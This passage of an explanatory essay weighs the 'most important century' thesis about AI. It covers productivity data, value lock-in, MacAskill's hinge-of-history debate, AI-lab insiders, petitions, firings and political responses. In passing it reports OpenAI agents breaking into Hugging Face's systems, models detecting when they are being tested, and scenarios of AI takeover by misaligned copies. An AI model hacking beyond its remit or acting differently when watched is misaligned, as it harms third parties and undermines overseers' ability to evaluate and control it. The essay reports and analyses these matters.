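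The economic value of these results is much harder to judge. For large enough tables, a method that needs n^2.25 steps is faster than the school method, which needs n^3, but the earlier record-setting methods had so much fixed overhead that nobody used them in practice. Although the proofs are excellent evidence that AI can do original intellectual work, they are very weak evidence that the economy is about to grow faster.

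### Why medicine and materials move more slowly

Gommers and colleagues published the full results of a Swedish breast-screening trial in *The Lancet* in January 2026. The trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to have their X-rays read either by two radiologists, the usual practice, or by radiologists with AI. Radiologists with AI found 80.5% of the cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% without it, and did not raise more false alarms. Interim results had shown that AI cut radiologists' reading work by 44%.

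The trial began in 2021, so the AI it tested is older than ChatGPT. Researchers enrolled women until late 2022 and then waited two years to count the cancers that appeared between screenings, since these show what the radiologists had missed. Such cancers were 12% less common with AI, but even in a trial this large the difference could have been due to chance. A better model wouldn't have shortened the wait, which depended on how fast tumours grow. Equally good evidence about a 2026 model may not be available until about 2030.

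Materials research is also delayed because it can be hard to tell what a laboratory has made. In 2023 the A-Lab, a robotic laboratory in Berkeley, reported making 41 new materials in 17 days, with AI planning the experiments. Chemists who re-examined its X-ray data concluded that none of them was new. In many cases the robots had probably made a known compound whose atoms were arranged less neatly than the software assumed. AI has improved a great deal since then, but somebody still has to make each material, identify it and find out whether it is useful.

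These cases support Amodei's view that experiments would limit AI most at the start, and they don't refute his prediction for biology. Radiologists needed years of evidence to see a modest benefit, but he expects AI to produce treatments that work so well that small, short trials can show it. So far, no AI-designed treatment is a clear example.

### Which forecasts the evidence favours

Neither side made many precise forecasts for 2026. Narayanan and Kapoor expected people to adopt AI gradually and institutions to have barely begun to change. Amodei's compressed century starts only when powerful AI arrives, and MacAskill and Moorhouse's starts when AI can do nearly all the thinking in research. Clark, who told the International Monetary Fund that the singularity had begun, still expected science as a whole to speed up only "in the coming years". *AI 2027* was more specific. It describes junior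 programmers struggling to find work in late 2026, while people who can manage teams of AI systems do very well.

| What happened in 2026 | If AI spreads slowly | If AI will compress decades of progress into years |
|---|---|---|
| Output per hour rose 2.4% | Expected | Also fits, since the fast period hasn't started |
| Firms hired fewer young people for exposed jobs | Fits | *AI 2027* predicted this for programmers |
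| Two-thirds of French firms used AI and about a fifth gained | Expected | Also fits |
| AI companies' revenue multiplied | Faster than expected | Expected |
| AI settled famous mathematical problems | Surprising to those who doubted its creativity | Expected |
| Medical trials still took years | Expected | Fits, though the delay can't last |

The economic figures show that AI had not transformed the American economy by late 2026, but few serious proponents had predicted that it would by then. The figures are of very little use in choosing between the two views, because someone who expects rapid change to begin in 2028 and someone who never expects it could both have predicted productivity growth of 2.4%.

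Evidence from mathematics distinguishes these views better. AI's proofs count against Narayanan's doubts about its creativity, but they barely test his main claim, that testing, adoption and reorganisation take time, because a proof needs almost none of these. Someone could accept every mathematical result of 2026 and still expect AI to take decades to change hospitals and factories.

Revenue is more direct evidence against the slow view, because it measures adoption itself. Customers have increased their spending on AI much faster than factory owners took up electric motors. But much of that spending is on writing code, where agents fit into work that people already do on computers. AI's scores on the Remote Labor Index, which tests it on freelance projects, have risen steeply, suggesting that it can now do far more kinds of work than most firms use it for. On the slow view, this gap exists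 because firms need time to reorganise, while on the fast view it exists because agents only recently became good enough. Agents that could do many of the Index's projects had been on sale for less than a month when the latest productivity figures came out.

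## Whether a fast transition would settle the long-run future

Even if AI compresses decades of progress into years, this century need not matter more than later ones. The industrial revolution transformed daily life, but someone who claimed in 1800 that no later period could matter as much might well have been wrong. Automated AI research supports the claim that enormous change is coming, but the pivotal-century thesis also requires the effects of that change to last and to outweigh those of whatever happens in any later century.

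The restated argument often uses MacAskill and Moorhouse's idea of grand challenges to connect a fast transition to lasting importance. Forethought defines a grand challenge as a development for which our decisions change the expected value of the future by at least 0.1% of the gap between immediate extinction and an ideal civilisation. This threshold is low, since ten separate challenges that only just met it would together account for about 1% of that gap. A decade could therefore be full of grand challenges without being the most important in history, although MacAskill and Moorhouse think some challenges are far above the threshold.

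### How the effects could last

Four of the challenges could have effects that last indefinitely, and each depends on several assumptions.

| Route | Why the effects might last | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Takeover by AI | AI systems disempower people and build a civilisation of their own | Their goals conflict with ours, they can overpower us, and their goals stay much the same afterwards |
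| Concentrated power | A ruler with obedient AI soldiers and officials no longer needs human supporters | One group gets far ahead, its AI stays loyal, and no rival overthrows it |
| Fixed values | People design AI systems or children to share their beliefs, or make their own beliefs unshakeable | The technology works, powerful people choose to use it, and they don't lose out to more flexible rivals |
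| Claims to space | Whoever settles a star system first keeps it | Settlement soon becomes possible, and star systems are easier to defend than to attack |

A society's values could become fixed without a police state. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), MacAskill argues that a dictator who could design the population would not need to monitor it, because nobody would want to rebel. A democracy could also fix its values by accident. If moral progress depends on each generation growing up with somewhat different views from the last, that progress might end once parents could choose their children's views.

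Space settlement could follow an intelligence explosion sooner than one might expect. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that launching ten billion one-kilogram probes at 99% of the speed of light would take less energy than the Sun gives out in a minute. That is about one probe for every reachable galaxy. Supplying the energy is probably the easier part, though. Each probe would also have to slow down, survive and build an industry from local materials, and nobody has made a machine that can build such an industry even on Earth.

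A common objection is that the effects of present actions will fade over millions of years, unless humanity goes extinct. MacAskill replies that many who say this also want to prevent an AI takeover, which would probably still leave a thriving civilisation. To call that a disaster for the distant future, they must believe the values of whoever is in charge can make a lasting difference. The same reasoning could then apply to a human dictatorship. This is a good reply to people who worry about AI takeover, but it doesn't show that any particular set of values would last.

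### How AI could keep an institution unchanged

*AGI and Lock-in*, by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, makes the fullest argument that institutions could last. They say that a feature of the world becomes locked in when it could have ended up many different ways beforehand and far fewer are likely afterwards, even if the feature keeps changing.

MacAskill illustrates their argument with a dominant world power that wants to preserve a constitution. It trains an AI to understand and enforce the constitution, and makes sure that every military and police robot obeys. It stores copies of the AI in many places. As the working version learns and changes over the years, the government loads an original copy to check that the goals are still the same, as if Americans could ask James Madison what he had meant.

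Keeping several copies of an AI makes gradual corruption very unlikely. Suppose each copy has a 1% chance of being damaged between checks, and the majority decides which version is right. With three copies, a majority would be damaged about once in 3,400 checks. With five, it would happen about once in 100,000. This assumes that the copies fail independently. If the AI misunderstood its constitution from the start, every copy would have the same misunderstanding, and someone who controlled the checks could replace all the copies at once.

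The plan therefore assumes that developers can reliably give an AI a complicated goal, that the AI can handle situations its makers never imagined, and that nobody outside the system is strong enough to destroy it. It also assumes that someone wants permanence. Many rulers have tried to entrench themselves, but this is better evidence that people want permanence than that they can achieve it.

A government could start with only part of the system. MacAskill describes a "lock-in escape velocity", at which leaders who are secure for ten years use that time to become secure for another 20, then 40, and so on. If they have a 10% chance of losing power in the first period, and that chance halves each period, they have about an 81% chance of never losing it. If the chance stays at 10% per period, they will eventually lose power, but they have a 35% chance of surviving the first ten periods, which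 together last more than 10,000 years.

Karnofsky regarded lock-in as one of the least developed parts of his series. *Weak point in "most important century"* lists what has kept past rulers from freezing their societies: they died, new generations replaced the old, natural disasters struck, and no government could watch everyone. Advanced technology might remove all of these obstacles. Karnofsky was less sure that it would end competition, because a government with complete control at home could still be attacked from abroad. Competition would stop causing change only if one power won a lasting lead, if the powers divided up space and kept to the agreement, or if defence became much easier than attack.

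Competition could also produce a predictable future without anyone planning it. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, the economist Robin Hanson objects that MacAskill's idea of lock-in mixes two processes. In one, an immortal power takes over the world and prevents any deviation from its values. In the other, decentralised competition makes the fittest values the most common. If competition would produce the same values wherever it began, the future could become predictable without supporting the thesis, because choices made this century would have little effect on those values.

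### MacAskill's case that the crucial time is probably not now

Six years before these forecasts for 2027, MacAskill argued against giving the present such a special place. In *Are we living at the most influential time in history?* (2019), he wrote that his impression was that many longtermists, people who think the very distant future matters most, gave more than a 30% chance that this was the most influential century ever. In *Are we living at the hinge of history?* (2020), he defines influence as how much good a person can expect to do by spending a given amount of resources directly rather than investing them for later. He concludes that we are unlikely to be among the most influential people who will ever live.

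He starts from the number of people still to come. If there will be a trillion trillion, a randomly chosen person has a one in a million trillion chance of being among the million most influential. Even with only a hundred trillion people, the chance is one in 100 million. Raising that chance to one in ten would take evidence about ten million times more likely if the claim is true than if it is false. He estimates that a typical successful medical trial provides a factor of about three.

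People who seem to find such evidence should also suspect their own reasoning. If a supposedly shuffled pack of cards comes out in perfect order, there is good reason to doubt that anyone shuffled it. People also notice the importance of their own time more easily than that of other times. More than 2,000 years ago, the adviser Li Si urged the ruler of the Chinese state of Qin to conquer his rivals because this was "the one moment in 10,000 ages".

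MacAskill also argues from past progress. An educated European in 1600 might have believed that witches could summon storms, and could have done nothing about an asteroid. People today know more and have better moral views, so they can do more good with the same resources. If knowledge keeps growing, later generations will be able to do even more.

Mogensen (2022), in *The hinge of history hypothesis*, finds a serious flaw in the argument from numbers. MacAskill assumes that humanity survives and spreads through the galaxy, but many people call this time crucial precisely because humanity might not survive. If N is the number of people still to come, in millions, the starting probability should be the average of 1/N over all the possible futures, which can be far larger than 1 divided by the average N. A 10% chance that the present generation of 7.7 billion is the last makes the probability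 at least

0.1 × 1/7,700 ≈ 1 in 77,000

That is still small, but it is more than ten trillion times MacAskill's figure. The result also depends on which centuries are compared. If there is a 10% chance that this century is humanity's last, there is at least a 10% chance that it is the most influential century left, since no others would follow. The argument from numbers is therefore a good reason for caution, but it can't rule out the thesis without an examination of the evidence about AI.

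Mogensen also doubts that MacAskill can separate spending from investing. Longtermists spend money now to get results in the far future, which looks a lot like investment. Early generations may seem uninfluential only because MacAskill's definition of influence leaves out most of what they did for later ones.

MacAskill accepted that two facts make the present unusual. Humanity still lives on one planet, so a single group can affect everyone, and technology is advancing too fast for the pace to last long. He thought these facts made it plausible that the most influential people would live within the next few thousand years, but gave much less reason to single out this century within that period.

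By 2025 he thought far more of the long-run future might be settled soon. In Forethought's essay on lasting effects, he expects the variance in the value of the future (how widely the possible outcomes differ in value) to fall by about a third this century. He attributes most of that fall to causes other than extinction or AI takeover. The total reduction can't exceed the original variance, so at most two later centuries could be expected to settle as much. This doesn't strictly contradict his earlier view, because a century can settle a great deal while most people in it have little influence. But it makes this century a strong candidate for the most important one.

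### Several revolutions may still be ahead

AI could be as important as the industrial revolution, and later transitions could still matter as much or more. Later generations might redesign human minds, settle other stars or discover something that nobody today can describe. If four great transitions lie ahead, and nobody has any reason to think one will matter more than another, the next has a one-in-four chance of being the most important.

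The next transition may still deserve most of today's attention. People can test current AI systems and pass laws about them, but they don't know what the fourth transition will involve. If an hour of work is ten times as likely to help with the next transition as with any later one, it does ten times as much good when spent on the next one.

MacAskill's alternative was to save money for people who will know more. A fund earning 5% a year would grow about 17,000-fold in 200 years, which seems to outweigh a tenfold advantage. But if that return is only one percentage point above economic growth, the fund's share of the world economy would grow just sevenfold, and the fund would first have to survive the AI transition. If AI speeds up research enormously, better knowledge might also arrive within years, which would be a reason to postpone permanent decisions. However, MacAskill and Moorhouse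 warn that some agreements, such as one to share power, may be possible only before the intelligence explosion.

Early transitions can also determine whether later ones happen. Suppose each of the four is worth one unit if it goes well, and each has a 10% chance of a disaster that prevents all the later ones. Removing the danger from the first adds about 0.34 units to the expected total. Removing it from the fourth adds only 0.07, because humanity may never get that far and no later transitions depend on the result.

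David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, has shown that a dangerous future limits how much this reply can achieve. In *High Risk, Low Reward* (2023), he considers a world that faces the same risk of extinction, r, in every century. If each century that humanity survives is worth v, the future is worth

v × (1 − r) / r

If the risk is 20% in every century, the expected value of the future is four centuries' worth. Removing the risk from this century adds only one more, because the danger returns in the next. Safety work today has astronomical value only if the risk soon becomes very low and stays low. If it fell to 0.01% per century after this one, removing this century's 20% risk would add about 2,000 centuries' worth of value. Thorstad doubts that the usual reasons for expecting such a fall, including economic growth and settlement of other planets, are strong enough.

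Thorstad's criticism is a problem for people who expect many more dangerous revolutions but still think this one will settle the long-run future. They could answer that well-controlled AI or a stable world order would protect humanity from later dangers, but then their case depends even more on lasting institutions. In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis*, Thorstad also questions whether there will be an intelligence explosion, partly because good ideas get harder to find, so he would dispute both that the change will be enormous and that it will be permanent.

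Karnofsky answered the objection from later revolutions differently. He imagined three equally likely futures: governments fix their values, competition fills the galaxy with its most aggressive inhabitants, or the world stays open and unpredictable. Even if the world stayed open and many great events followed, the most important development might have been whatever kept it open. This answer works only if the other two futures are real possibilities this century, since otherwise the future would have stayed open anyway.

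AI might also bring the later transitions forward. If it compresses centuries of discovery into a few decades, several of the four could happen before 2100. This century would then have a better claim to be the most important, although the arrival of automated research might not be its most important event.

### What changes when the century becomes a decade

Karnofsky expected the crucial period to look shorter as history sped up. In the Cold Takes post on what he meant by "most important century", he imagines the first bacteria living in the "most important 5-billion-year period" and a digital person in 2080 living in the most important decade. Both descriptions could be right, because the decade lies inside the longer period.

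People who now call the coming decade decisive usually mean that choices made soon will have large effects that are hard to reverse. This is a more modest claim than saying this century is the most important, because it could be true even if a later century matters more, and even if nobody ever settles another star or locks in a set of values. Karnofsky thought most of his argument held without lock-in.

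The new claim about dates is much stronger than the one made in 2021. If AI automates research in 2045, the 2021 series will have been right about the century, but predictions of a decisive decade around 2030 will have been wrong. In 2021 Karnofsky thought it unlikely that transformative AI would arrive by 2036. The evidence gathered since then, including time horizons and METR's work at Anthropic, is a reason to raise the chance of an early date, but it is almost no help in judging how long the effects would last.

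## Proponents inside AI companies and governments, and how the argument was received

Several people who made the 2021 case now work for the companies and public bodies it was about. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith eventually led the Open Philanthropy team whose reports Karnofsky relied on. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) recalls that the hypotheses the team set out to test were summarized as "AI soon, AI fast, AI big, AI bad." Cotra's forecast addressed the first, and much of Carlsmith's work addressed the last. The team wanted its reasoning to be clear enough that readers who didn't trust its staff could follow it and either accept it or find the mistake.

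| | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Holden Karnofsky | Open Philanthropy, until April 2024 | Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, then Anthropic from January 2025 |
| Joe Carlsmith | Open Philanthropy, until October 2025 | Anthropic, from November 2025 |
| Ajeya Cotra | Open Philanthropy, later renamed Coefficient Giving | METR |
| Paul Christiano | OpenAI, then the Alignment Research Center | US AI Safety Institute from April 2024; on OpenAI's board by November 2026 |
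| Daniel Kokotajlo | OpenAI, until 2024 | AI Futures Project |

Karnofsky helped run Open Philanthropy until July 2023, according to Berger's *Holden Karnofsky is Leaving Open Phil for the Carnegie Endowment* (2024). At Anthropic, he works on designing the Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's main safety policy, according to his profile at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center. Carlsmith joined Anthropic to help write Claude's constitution. Cotra led Coefficient Giving's technical safety programme in 2024 and now studies how people might lose control of advanced AI, according to METR's staff profile, *Ajeya Cotra*.

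In April 2024 the Commerce Department made Christiano head of AI safety at its new AI Safety Institute, where his job was to design and run tests of advanced models that raised national security concerns, Axios (2024) reported. In June 2025 the Trump administration re-established the institute as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), according to NIST, the standards agency that houses it.

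According to The Decoder, Kokotajlo was one of at least seven AGI safety staff who left OpenAI in the months after November 2023, amid a reported loss of trust in Altman. The group also included William Saunders and Jan Leike, who had helped lead the Superalignment team. Kokotajlo moved away from the industry, but Leike and Saunders now work at Anthropic, another AI company.

### A conflict of interest older than the job

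Karnofsky had a close tie to Anthropic long before he worked there, so his 2021 argument was not entirely an outsider's view of the industry. In the acknowledgements of the 2021 series on Cold Takes, he thanks "my wife Daniela Amodei" for reading the earliest drafts. She is Anthropic's president and co-founded the company with her brother Dario and others. Karnofsky also wrote that a huge amount of his thinking came from Carl Shulman, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano.

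Karnofsky's marriage to the president of a major AI company was one reason he left Open Philanthropy. He explained in *Joining the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace* (Karnofsky, 2024) that he no longer did much work on grants, but people were unsure how much he influenced them, and his marriage made this a particular problem. Adam Scholl, commenting on the post, thought the conflict of interest mattered even more if Karnofsky was going to influence national policy. He guessed that Karnofsky might be among the ten people who would lose the most money if AI development paused.

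Karnofsky replied that his wife had no immediate plan to sell or give away all her shares. The decision was hers, and the shares carried important voting rights. He also doubted that selling them would help much, since he still couldn't claim to be impartial while married to the company's president. He noted that he had publicly said the world would pause AI development if it were up to him, and that almost everything he advocated would, if anything, make the shares less valuable.

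That is clearly true of a pause, but less clearly of company safety policies. A policy that reassures customers and regulators could make Anthropic more valuable, especially if rivals find it harder to meet the same standard. Because Karnofsky is open about his interests, readers know to make some allowance for them, but they still have to guess how much.

The circle of people who evaluate AI companies is also small. Karnofsky used to be an unpaid adviser to METR, according to METR's *Holden Karnofsky*, and METR grew out of Christiano's Alignment Research Center. Agreement among METR, Cotra and Anthropic's staff therefore counts as fewer than three independent opinions, though these ties don't show that METR's assessment of Anthropic was biased.

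### From vigilance to company safety policies

In 2021 Karnofsky compared the world to passengers arguing about the noise or how to make their seat belts comfortable as their plane speeds down a runway. He felt "underqualified and ignorant about what to do next" and advised readers to prepare and not to rush.

Two years later he had a plan. He set it out on the 80,000 Hours podcast in July 2023, in an episode that Wiblin and Harris (2023) published as *#158*. It had four parts:

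- research on how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend
- standards for AI systems, with monitoring to check that companies meet them
- an AI company that is both successful and careful
- security good enough to stop thieves from stealing the models

Karnofsky said he usually sympathises with people who would rather deal with problems as they come up. He made an exception for AI because it might go from roughly human level to transforming science within months or years, which would leave too little time to adapt. He also thought AI could be dangerous without becoming smarter than people. If companies could run enormous numbers of copies with the abilities of capable humans, and those copies had different goals from ours, people might lose control simply because they were outnumbered.

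The copies could also help with safety, since a few months of work by so many AI researchers might equal thousands of years of human research. Karnofsky told Wiblin and Harris that he thought this could work, though in some ways he hated the idea because it puts off the problem until the world is changing fastest and relies on systems that nobody yet trusts. He also had mixed feelings about a careful AI company, which could pay for safety research and influence regulation but could also leave everyone with less time to prepare. He said he wasn't recommending that people start one.

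By April 2024 he was concentrating on one part of the plan, looking for early warning signs and committing in advance to a response. For example, a company would commit to having certain protections in place before going further if tests showed that a model could seriously help someone make a biological weapon. If the protections weren't ready, the company would pause. People who disagree about when dangerous AI will arrive can still agree on such a rule, because it takes effect only if tests find a dangerous capability.

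The weakness of voluntary policies is that a company can change its own. Carlsmith mentioned complaints that Anthropic had failed to define some warning signs by the time its policy required, and had narrowed a security requirement so that it didn't cover employees with access to the model. He thought the company's choices might have been reasonable, but he saw the possibility of such changes as a reason not to rely heavily on voluntary policies, particularly as competition grows.

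### Whether the jobs or the evidence changed their views

Karnofsky was recommending standards and monitoring 18 months before he joined Anthropic, so that job can't have caused the greater emphasis on practical work. New evidence is a natural explanation. When he made those recommendations, GPT-4 had been out for four months, and there were finally models worth testing for dangerous abilities.

His forecast also changed before he took the job. In 2021 he gave transformative AI a more than 10% chance of arriving by 2036. By spring 2024 he gave it the same chance of arriving within a few years. Forecasters on Metaculus, most of whom presumably don't work at AI companies, had shortened their timelines too. This is fairly good evidence that something other than employment was shortening the forecasts.

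His choice of remedies is harder to explain. His wife already worked at Anthropic when the series came out, so there are no writings on the most important century from before that family tie to compare with the later ones. Someone who thought AI development should ideally pause might work on company policies because a pause seemed unlikely, but also because it was easier to favour a remedy that lets his wife's company carry on. Both motives would lead to the same work, so they can't be told apart from the public record. The record also doesn't show whether he would have campaigned for a pause if he hadn't joined Anthropic.

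Carlsmith made the comparison easier by writing down his views two weeks before he started. He thought the technology that companies like Anthropic were building had at least a 10% chance of destroying humanity's entire future. He also thought that no company had an adequate plan for building superintelligence safely, and that a wiser world wouldn't let any of them try yet. If he later sounds less worried, readers may still not know whether the evidence or his colleagues changed his mind, because he declined to rule out that what he learned would bring him closer to their views.

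People also choose jobs partly because of beliefs they already hold. Someone who expects AI to transform the world has more reason to join an AI company than someone who expects it to be a useful kind of software, and those who become most alarmed may leave. A company could end up full of people who expect transformative AI soon even if working there changed nobody's mind. It is therefore misleading to attribute differences between insiders' and outsiders' views to either money or superior knowledge.

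### What insiders can see and what they can say

Insiders see things that others can't, because they use unreleased models for months, read internal test results and watch how much of their own work the models take over. But they often can't share the details. Carlsmith's old team wrote for readers who didn't trust it, but the most important recent evidence on AI-driven research comes from METR's assessment of Anthropic, much of which the company redacted.

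Carlsmith was unusually specific about how his job at Anthropic might limit what he said. The company has to approve what he publishes about his work there. He can write freely about everything else, including AI, if he makes clear that he speaks only for himself. He did agree to keep the company's communications staff informed about what he was planning to write. He also expected informal pressure and a busy schedule to have some effect. To make leaving easier, he planned to limit his spending to what he could afford without the salary or the shares.

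Carlsmith took the job at Anthropic because he thought it might be the best way for him to help the transition to advanced AI go well. He also thought, with some doubt, that Anthropic was good for the world overall, but he didn't regard that as decisive. He believed a leading AI company can do useful things that others can't, such as revealing credible evidence of danger or showing what good safety practice looks like. But he distrusted hopes that depended on Anthropic doing these things even if they would cripple its business. One commenter replied that his post reads like a full justification for *not* working there, and that he should promote an international treaty. Another thought he had weighed the same arguments differently.

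A different charge is that warnings about AI are a form of advertising. Huamani (2026) writes in *‘Gambling with our lives’* that sceptics suspect companies talk about threats to humanity partly to make their products seem all-powerful. In September 2026, both Anthropic and OpenAI were preparing to sell shares to the public, which gave them an obvious reason to want investors to believe in powerful AI. A sincere warning and a promotional one can use the same words, so actions that require some sacrifice are a better test of the charge than statements are.

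### The petition that almost everyone could sign

On July 28, 2026, more than a thousand employees of AI companies published "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the American government to support an international effort to develop "the technical and governance tools" needed to control the pace of automated AI research. They didn't ask anyone to slow down yet. The signatories included Dario Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao, according to Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*.

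The statement came soon after OpenAI disclosed its agents' attack on Hugging Face. No company wanted to slow down alone and let less cautious rivals overtake it.

The petition is weak evidence of its signatories' sincerity because most of them risked very little by signing. Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed it, so few of their employees were defying their employer. It also included no demands on any one company, and rules that bind every company can suit the leading ones. Some people still thought signing might be risky. In a copy of the list from the first day, saved by akrolsmir (2026) as *Pacing the Frontier*, 267 of the 1,134 signatories, nearly a quarter, are anonymous.

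The signatories were also a small minority of the workforce. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, by Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes a count that puts them at 9.8% of Anthropic's staff, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's, based on employee numbers from LinkedIn. Senior people signed at a much higher rate. The figures don't show that 90% of Anthropic's staff disagreed with the letter, since many who didn't sign may never have considered it.

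Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has warned about superintelligence for many years, thought the statement was far too mild. He argued that if engineers disagreed about whether a bridge had a small or a very large chance of collapsing, the authorities would close it at once, and nobody would begin a joint statement by praising the better commutes it might bring. Mowshowitz replied that the wording was deliberately vague, which allowed people with very different fears to sign. Some signatories went much further in their own comments, including Leo Gao of OpenAI, who wrote that the world was in a "deadly race towards an intelligence explosion" and had to slow down together to survive.

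The company endorsements look less impressive given that OpenAI in 2024 opposed SB 1047, a Californian bill to regulate the most powerful models. Supporting tools that governments might one day use is easier for a company than accepting a law that is about to take effect. Fortune (2024) reported that Kokotajlo and Saunders, who had both recently left OpenAI, told the bill's sponsor that the company's complaints "do not seem in good faith".

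OpenAI has since paused parts of its frontier model development, following the Hugging Face incident, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). Pachocki wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at maximum speed for much longer. A pause is hard to explain as advertising because it slows the company's own work, although OpenAI also had legal and commercial reasons to be careful after its models broke into another company's computers.

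### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had signed the petition, announced six weeks later that he was leaving Anthropic. He wrote on X that Anthropic and OpenAI were racing towards AI that improves itself and were "gambling with our lives". He said the people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that this was "not a marketing stunt". More than 100 million people saw the posts overnight, and two current Anthropic employees publicly agreed with him.

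Coxon told Axios in *Scoop* (2026) that he left Anthropic two months before his first shares would have vested. He argued that he therefore had nothing to gain from raising the company's valuation. That is true of Anthropic, but he still owned shares in OpenAI, his former employer, and those would gain value if dire warnings really did make AI companies more valuable. They would probably lose value if the warnings led to strict limits on AI. On balance, his resignation is good evidence that he meant what he said.

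It is much weaker evidence that Coxon was right. He had worked at Anthropic for only four months, and he told Axios that he hadn't seen the company compromise safety to stay ahead. He feared that competition would eventually force it to skip steps in overseeing its models. He also thought people were sometimes too paranoid about OpenAI and China, which helped them justify pressing on. The only firsthand observation he offered was that models routinely detect when researchers are testing them. Amodei had reported something similar in January.

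Anthropic didn't immediately respond to an Associated Press request for comment. It had recently said it would put safety before speed when the two conflicted. Four days after Coxon's announcement, Amodei published his essay calling for slower progress.

Resignations also attract far more attention than decisions to stay. Mrinank Sharma, who led safeguards research at Anthropic, had earlier resigned with a letter warning that "the world is in peril". More than ten million people viewed it, according to Notebookcheck. By the LinkedIn figures, Anthropic and OpenAI together employ about 16,000 people, so a few would probably leave in alarm even if most of the staff were fairly comfortable. The petition is better evidence of how common the concern is, though the resignations better show how strongly some people feel it.

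### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

In early October 2026, OpenAI fired Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. All three had worked on safety and signed the petition, and Wang says she coined its term "pacing". Korbak had been METR's technical contact during its investigation of the Hugging Face incident.

OpenAI said that "a thorough investigation" had found the three safety researchers broke clear policies on handling sensitive information, according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). The company denied that the dismissals had anything to do with safety concerns or speaking out, and said its work required a high degree of trust. It didn't explain what the researchers had done.

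The fired researchers, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, gave their account in a letter to OpenAI's safety committees, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. They said they had followed the company's working norms at the time. They argued that employees would stop raising concerns and working closely with outside experts if behaviour that was normal one month could get them fired the next. Korbak said he was told that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, though "talking to METR" was his job. According to the letter, which ABC News also describes in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), Balesni had removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them. Balesni believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of the company's short-term interests.

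Both accounts could be partly true. A researcher might share something that a written policy forbids while doing what colleagues had long done and managers had tolerated. To decide between them, an outsider would need to see the policy, the messages and how OpenAI had treated similar cases. In a precedent from April 2024, OpenAI fired Leopold Aschenbrenner for allegedly leaking information, as Woo and Palazzolo reported in *OpenAI Researchers, Including Ally of Sutskever, Fired for Alleged Leaking*. In that case too, it wasn't clear what he was accused of leaking.

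Unlike Coxon, the three researchers didn't choose to give up their jobs, so their dismissals are weak evidence of whether they were sincere. The dismissals matter more for the credibility of the people who remain. Even if OpenAI was entirely justified, its staff may now be more careful about what they tell evaluators, so it is less reassuring than before when they raise no concerns.

### What the public thinks

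Most Americans share some of these worries. In October 2026, 64% of American adults, including majorities of both parties, said AI was developing too fast, and only 8% said too slowly, according to AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026). Our World in Data's *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (2026) compares five surveys. It reports that 73% of respondents to a September Quinnipiac poll were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival.

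These answers show that the public would probably accept slower progress, but not that most people believe the pivotal-century thesis. Someone can think AI is moving too fast because of jobs, electricity bills or schoolwork. People can also easily tell a pollster they are "somewhat concerned" about human extinction and then vote on something else. Neither poll included a question about whether the effects of AI would outlast those of later centuries.

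Opinion also differs by region. *Global Attitudes on AI 2026*, an Ipsos survey of 32 countries, found that people in Asia and Latin America were more excited about AI, while people in Europe and North America were more nervous. An international agreement to slow AI development would need support from both groups.

### What politicians took from the argument

On September 14, 2026, President Trump called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax", the Associated Press reported in *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (2026). But less than three weeks later he announced an AI task force called the "Super Intelligence Force", led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force'* (2026).

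In early November Trump said he didn't mind "guardrails" as long as they didn't leave America far behind China, according to Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed* (2026). On November 19 he told foreign leaders that the "bad elements" of AI needed careful management, but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", Bloomberg reported in *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026).

His administration had already intervened more than that suggests. Over the summer it restricted several frontier models, with few published rules. Nolan reported that Anthropic suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 and offer it in restricted tiers. Trump has therefore accepted that AI matters greatly to national security and that some models are too dangerous to release freely, but not that America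 should slow down or that general laws should decide when a company has to stop.

Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, came closer to the argument about automated research. In a speech on November 30, which his office published as *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), he warned that AI might soon reach a tipping point where it improves itself without human direction. He called on countries to agree that humans must always keep control. Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use.

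Those four subjects don't include a limit on the pace of progress, which "Pacing the Frontier" said governments should be able to set. Independent checks would still be a useful start, since countries can't enforce a limit without knowing what companies are training. Burnham also indicated that international principles should come before a British AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). That order avoids putting British companies at a disadvantage, but it makes action depend on countries such as the United States, whose president opposes strong rules.

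Senator Bernie Sanders went furthest, saying the day after Coxon's announcement that he would introduce a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence. Huamani reported his reasoning that the people building the technology admit it could threaten humanity's future. Sanders treated the insiders' warnings as an admission against their own interest, whereas sceptics see them as marketing.

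All three politicians took up the parts of the argument that call for decisions now about control, security or competition with China. Their proposals don't depend on the claim that values could become fixed for billions of years, or on any comparison with later centuries. Governments can agree to keep people in charge of AI without deciding whether this century is the most important one, and voters who find that question absurd can still support these proposals.
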